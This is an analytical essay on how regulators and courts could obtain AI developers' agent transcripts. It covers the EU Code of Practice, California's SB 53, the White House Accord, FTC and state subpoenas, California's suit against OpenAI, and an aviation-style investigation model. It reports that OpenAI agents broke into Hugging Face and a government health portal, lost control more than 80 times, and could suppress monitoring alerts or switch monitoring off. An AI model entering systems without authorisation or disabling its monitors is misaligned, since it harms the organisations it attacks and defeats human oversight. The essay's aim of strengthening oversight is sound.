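OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter comes closer than the Act to requiring transcripts. When a developer releases one of the most capable models, it sends the AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as an agent's full run, from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more.

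Random selection stops a developer from sending only its best-behaved runs, but five samples are far too few to estimate how often an agent misbehaves. If it misbehaved in one run in ten, five random runs would contain no misbehaviour about 59% of the time.

Signatories also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. Signatories give independent researchers access to the models' chains of thought, where available, and to versions with few safeguards.

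Under the Code, the deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, and up to 15 days for some other harms. The report should trace the causes and describe the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. The developer keeps the records it gathers for at least five years. These could include the transcripts behind the incident, but only if the developer recognises the incident as serious before the transcripts are deleted on its ordinary schedule.

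### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is broader than the EU's logging duty in one respect, because it applies to frontier developers however customers use their models. As enacted, it requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could describe the Hugging Face attack in one paragraph, although the transcripts contain billions of tokens.

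The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks. If they redact a document they publish under the law, they must explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule would cover a transcript only if the developer had included it in such a document. From 2027 the emergency office is due to publish anonymised, aggregated yearly summaries of the incidents, so a software company choosing a coding agent couldn't use them to compare suppliers.

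*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. Developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Anthropic, for instance, made Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. The guide proposes a single form of report for all three regimes and lists indicators to include. It suggests that developers share the indicators on insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence.

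If every developer reported the same indicators, a regulator could compare them much more easily than free-form incident reports. But each company would still be summarising its own logs, and the regulator would need the transcripts to check whether the companies had counted in the same way.

California legislators have also considered who should check developers' safety practices. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify them, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Members of Congress are debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A register of auditors could exclude those with obvious conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't by itself make two auditors' figures comparable.

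### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord is a "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls".

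Nobody can sue a company for breaking the Accord, but it has already had some effect. OpenAI cited its promise of independent assessments under the Accord as one reason for its November agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those agreements will let METR sample runs from a large training run, which is more than an incident report to California would contain.

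In October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the problems (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its own framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Reuters notes that developers have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers found them.

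### What the FTC could learn

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi's source said that each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to question executives under oath and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

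The FTC is asking both companies, so it could be the first American body to hold comparable records from two frontier developers. It could check whether both companies' monitors flagged the same kind of behaviour and how long staff took to respond. However, its inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive conduct towards consumers, so it may look mainly for gaps between what the companies advertised and what their staff knew. It could use an internal report of poor monitoring to help prove such a case, but not a careful count of a million harmless runs.

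Federal law generally keeps documents that the FTC obtains through such demands confidential unless the agency uses them in a case. The public may wait years for the findings and might never see the underlying logs.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

Fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). They also asked the company to protect employees who report harmful conduct and to stop the testing until it could show that the tests were safe.

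One of the fifteen, the Alabama Attorney General, went further with *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which orders OpenAI to produce all documents relating to the July intrusion and the testing behind it, including any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves. It defines a document as a record of any kind, however stored, which is broad enough to include transcripts. It also covers other incidents in which OpenAI's agents entered systems without authorisation.

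Alabama's subpoena would help with two problems that the outside investigators faced at OpenAI. They had only OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts they read were unredacted. The subpoena requires the company to produce every document unredacted, except for legally privileged material. OpenAI had also erased the agents' earliest messages when it replaced their software repository on 6 July. Under the subpoena, it must say who destroyed any relevant document, when and why, so Alabama could require it to explain that decision. Whoever compiles the answers must also supply an affidavit.

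Alabama's instructions were written for office documents, though, and specify an image of every page along with searchable text. At about 500 tokens a page, a transcript of three million tokens would become 6,000 images. The state's lawyers could search the text for a phrase but might struggle to match each tool result to its command unless OpenAI also supplied the original files.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October and sued the company on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

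IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these 80 cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. "Losing control" could range from an agent opening a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody has published the number of test runs that produced the 80 cases, so readers can't calculate a rate.

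In its complaint, on which no court has ruled, California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiry by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it had briefed Attorney General Rob Bonta's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

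Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side can demand the other's evidence. A court has already made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs in a copyright case, and transcripts of internal tests should raise fewer privacy problems because they contain no customers' conversations. Records of the less famous incidents might be the most useful. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about those incidents.

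Monitoring records could be just as important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If agents did either during any of the 80 incidents, a transcript might be the only evidence left.

A settlement could end the case before much of this becomes public. The penalties may be too small to prevent one, because California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. That would total $200,000 per defendant if the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, but the court could count many more if it found that OpenAI had misled individual consumers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models, which could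 cost far more.

Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Unless that examination leads to a similar demand for records, California will learn a lot about one developer but have little to compare it with.

### Should serious incidents open the logs?

In US aviation, by contrast, an independent federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates airliner crashes. It can take the flight recorders, inspect the wreckage and compel witnesses to give evidence. The airline and the manufacturer contribute their engineers' expertise, but the NTSB writes the analysis. Its job is to find the causes and recommend changes. Courts can't use its final report as evidence in a suit for damages, and the agency does not release the cockpit audio to the public.

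If these rules applied to AI, a developer that had a serious incident would have to stop deleting related logs, notify the investigator, and hand over the transcripts and the models involved. The investigator, not the company, would decide what to ask. In the OpenAI case, an official investigator could have asked whether training had rewarded the agents' behaviour, which was not among the questions agreed for the outside review.

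Compulsory access would also treat developers more equally. At present, a company that gives outsiders access may have 91 pages of unflattering detail written about it, while one that refuses can publish a short statement.

Legal powers to investigate are of little use if the records are gone, so a duty to investigate would need a duty to keep certain logs for a minimum period. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the last two hours of sound, recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. The NTSB also found that Boeing had made no record of removing the panel at its factory. A developer that deletes transcripts after 30 days could leave investigators without the records they need, especially if it takes months to notice an incident.

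Sending transcripts of a successful attack to a government agency carries serious risks, because they can contain working instructions for repeating the attack and the copies would give thieves another target. Investigators could avoid most of this risk by reading the logs on the developer's premises, as the outsiders did at OpenAI, provided the developer couldn't watch their searches.

The outside investigators' work at OpenAI used about $400,000 of AI credits. Doing the same for all 80 of the company's reported losses of control would cost about $32 million, and most of them probably don't warrant a full investigation. So the law would need a threshold for requiring one, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's systems or an agent disabling its monitor.

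The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broad duty to report would overwhelm regulators with minor cases, and that short deadlines make reports unreliable because companies have to explain the causes before they understand them. It also argues that companies share less when they fear penalties. Its members are the developers that would have to comply, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but OpenAI's conduct gives some support to the argument about penalties. In August, OpenAI let three researchers read more than a thousand transcripts, which it said were unredacted. If California's complaint is accurate, it gave prosecutors a few dozen redacted messages that autumn.

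That contrast is a stronger argument for separating safety investigations from punishment, as aviation does, than for leaving access voluntary. OpenAI opened its logs in August on terms it could set, a protection that California's subpoena did not offer. If investigators had legal powers but nobody could use their reports to claim damages, engineers would have less reason to stay silent. However, people harmed by an agent would have to prove their case with other evidence. Developers might also respond by logging less, which is another reason to specify what they must keep.

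A crash investigation begins with a flight that went wrong, so it can't show how often that happens. The American airline industry has a separate programme for this called ASIAS, in which airlines pool data from routine flights and an outside organisation, MITRE, analyses it. An airline can compare its own record with the industry's, but it can't see a named competitor's.
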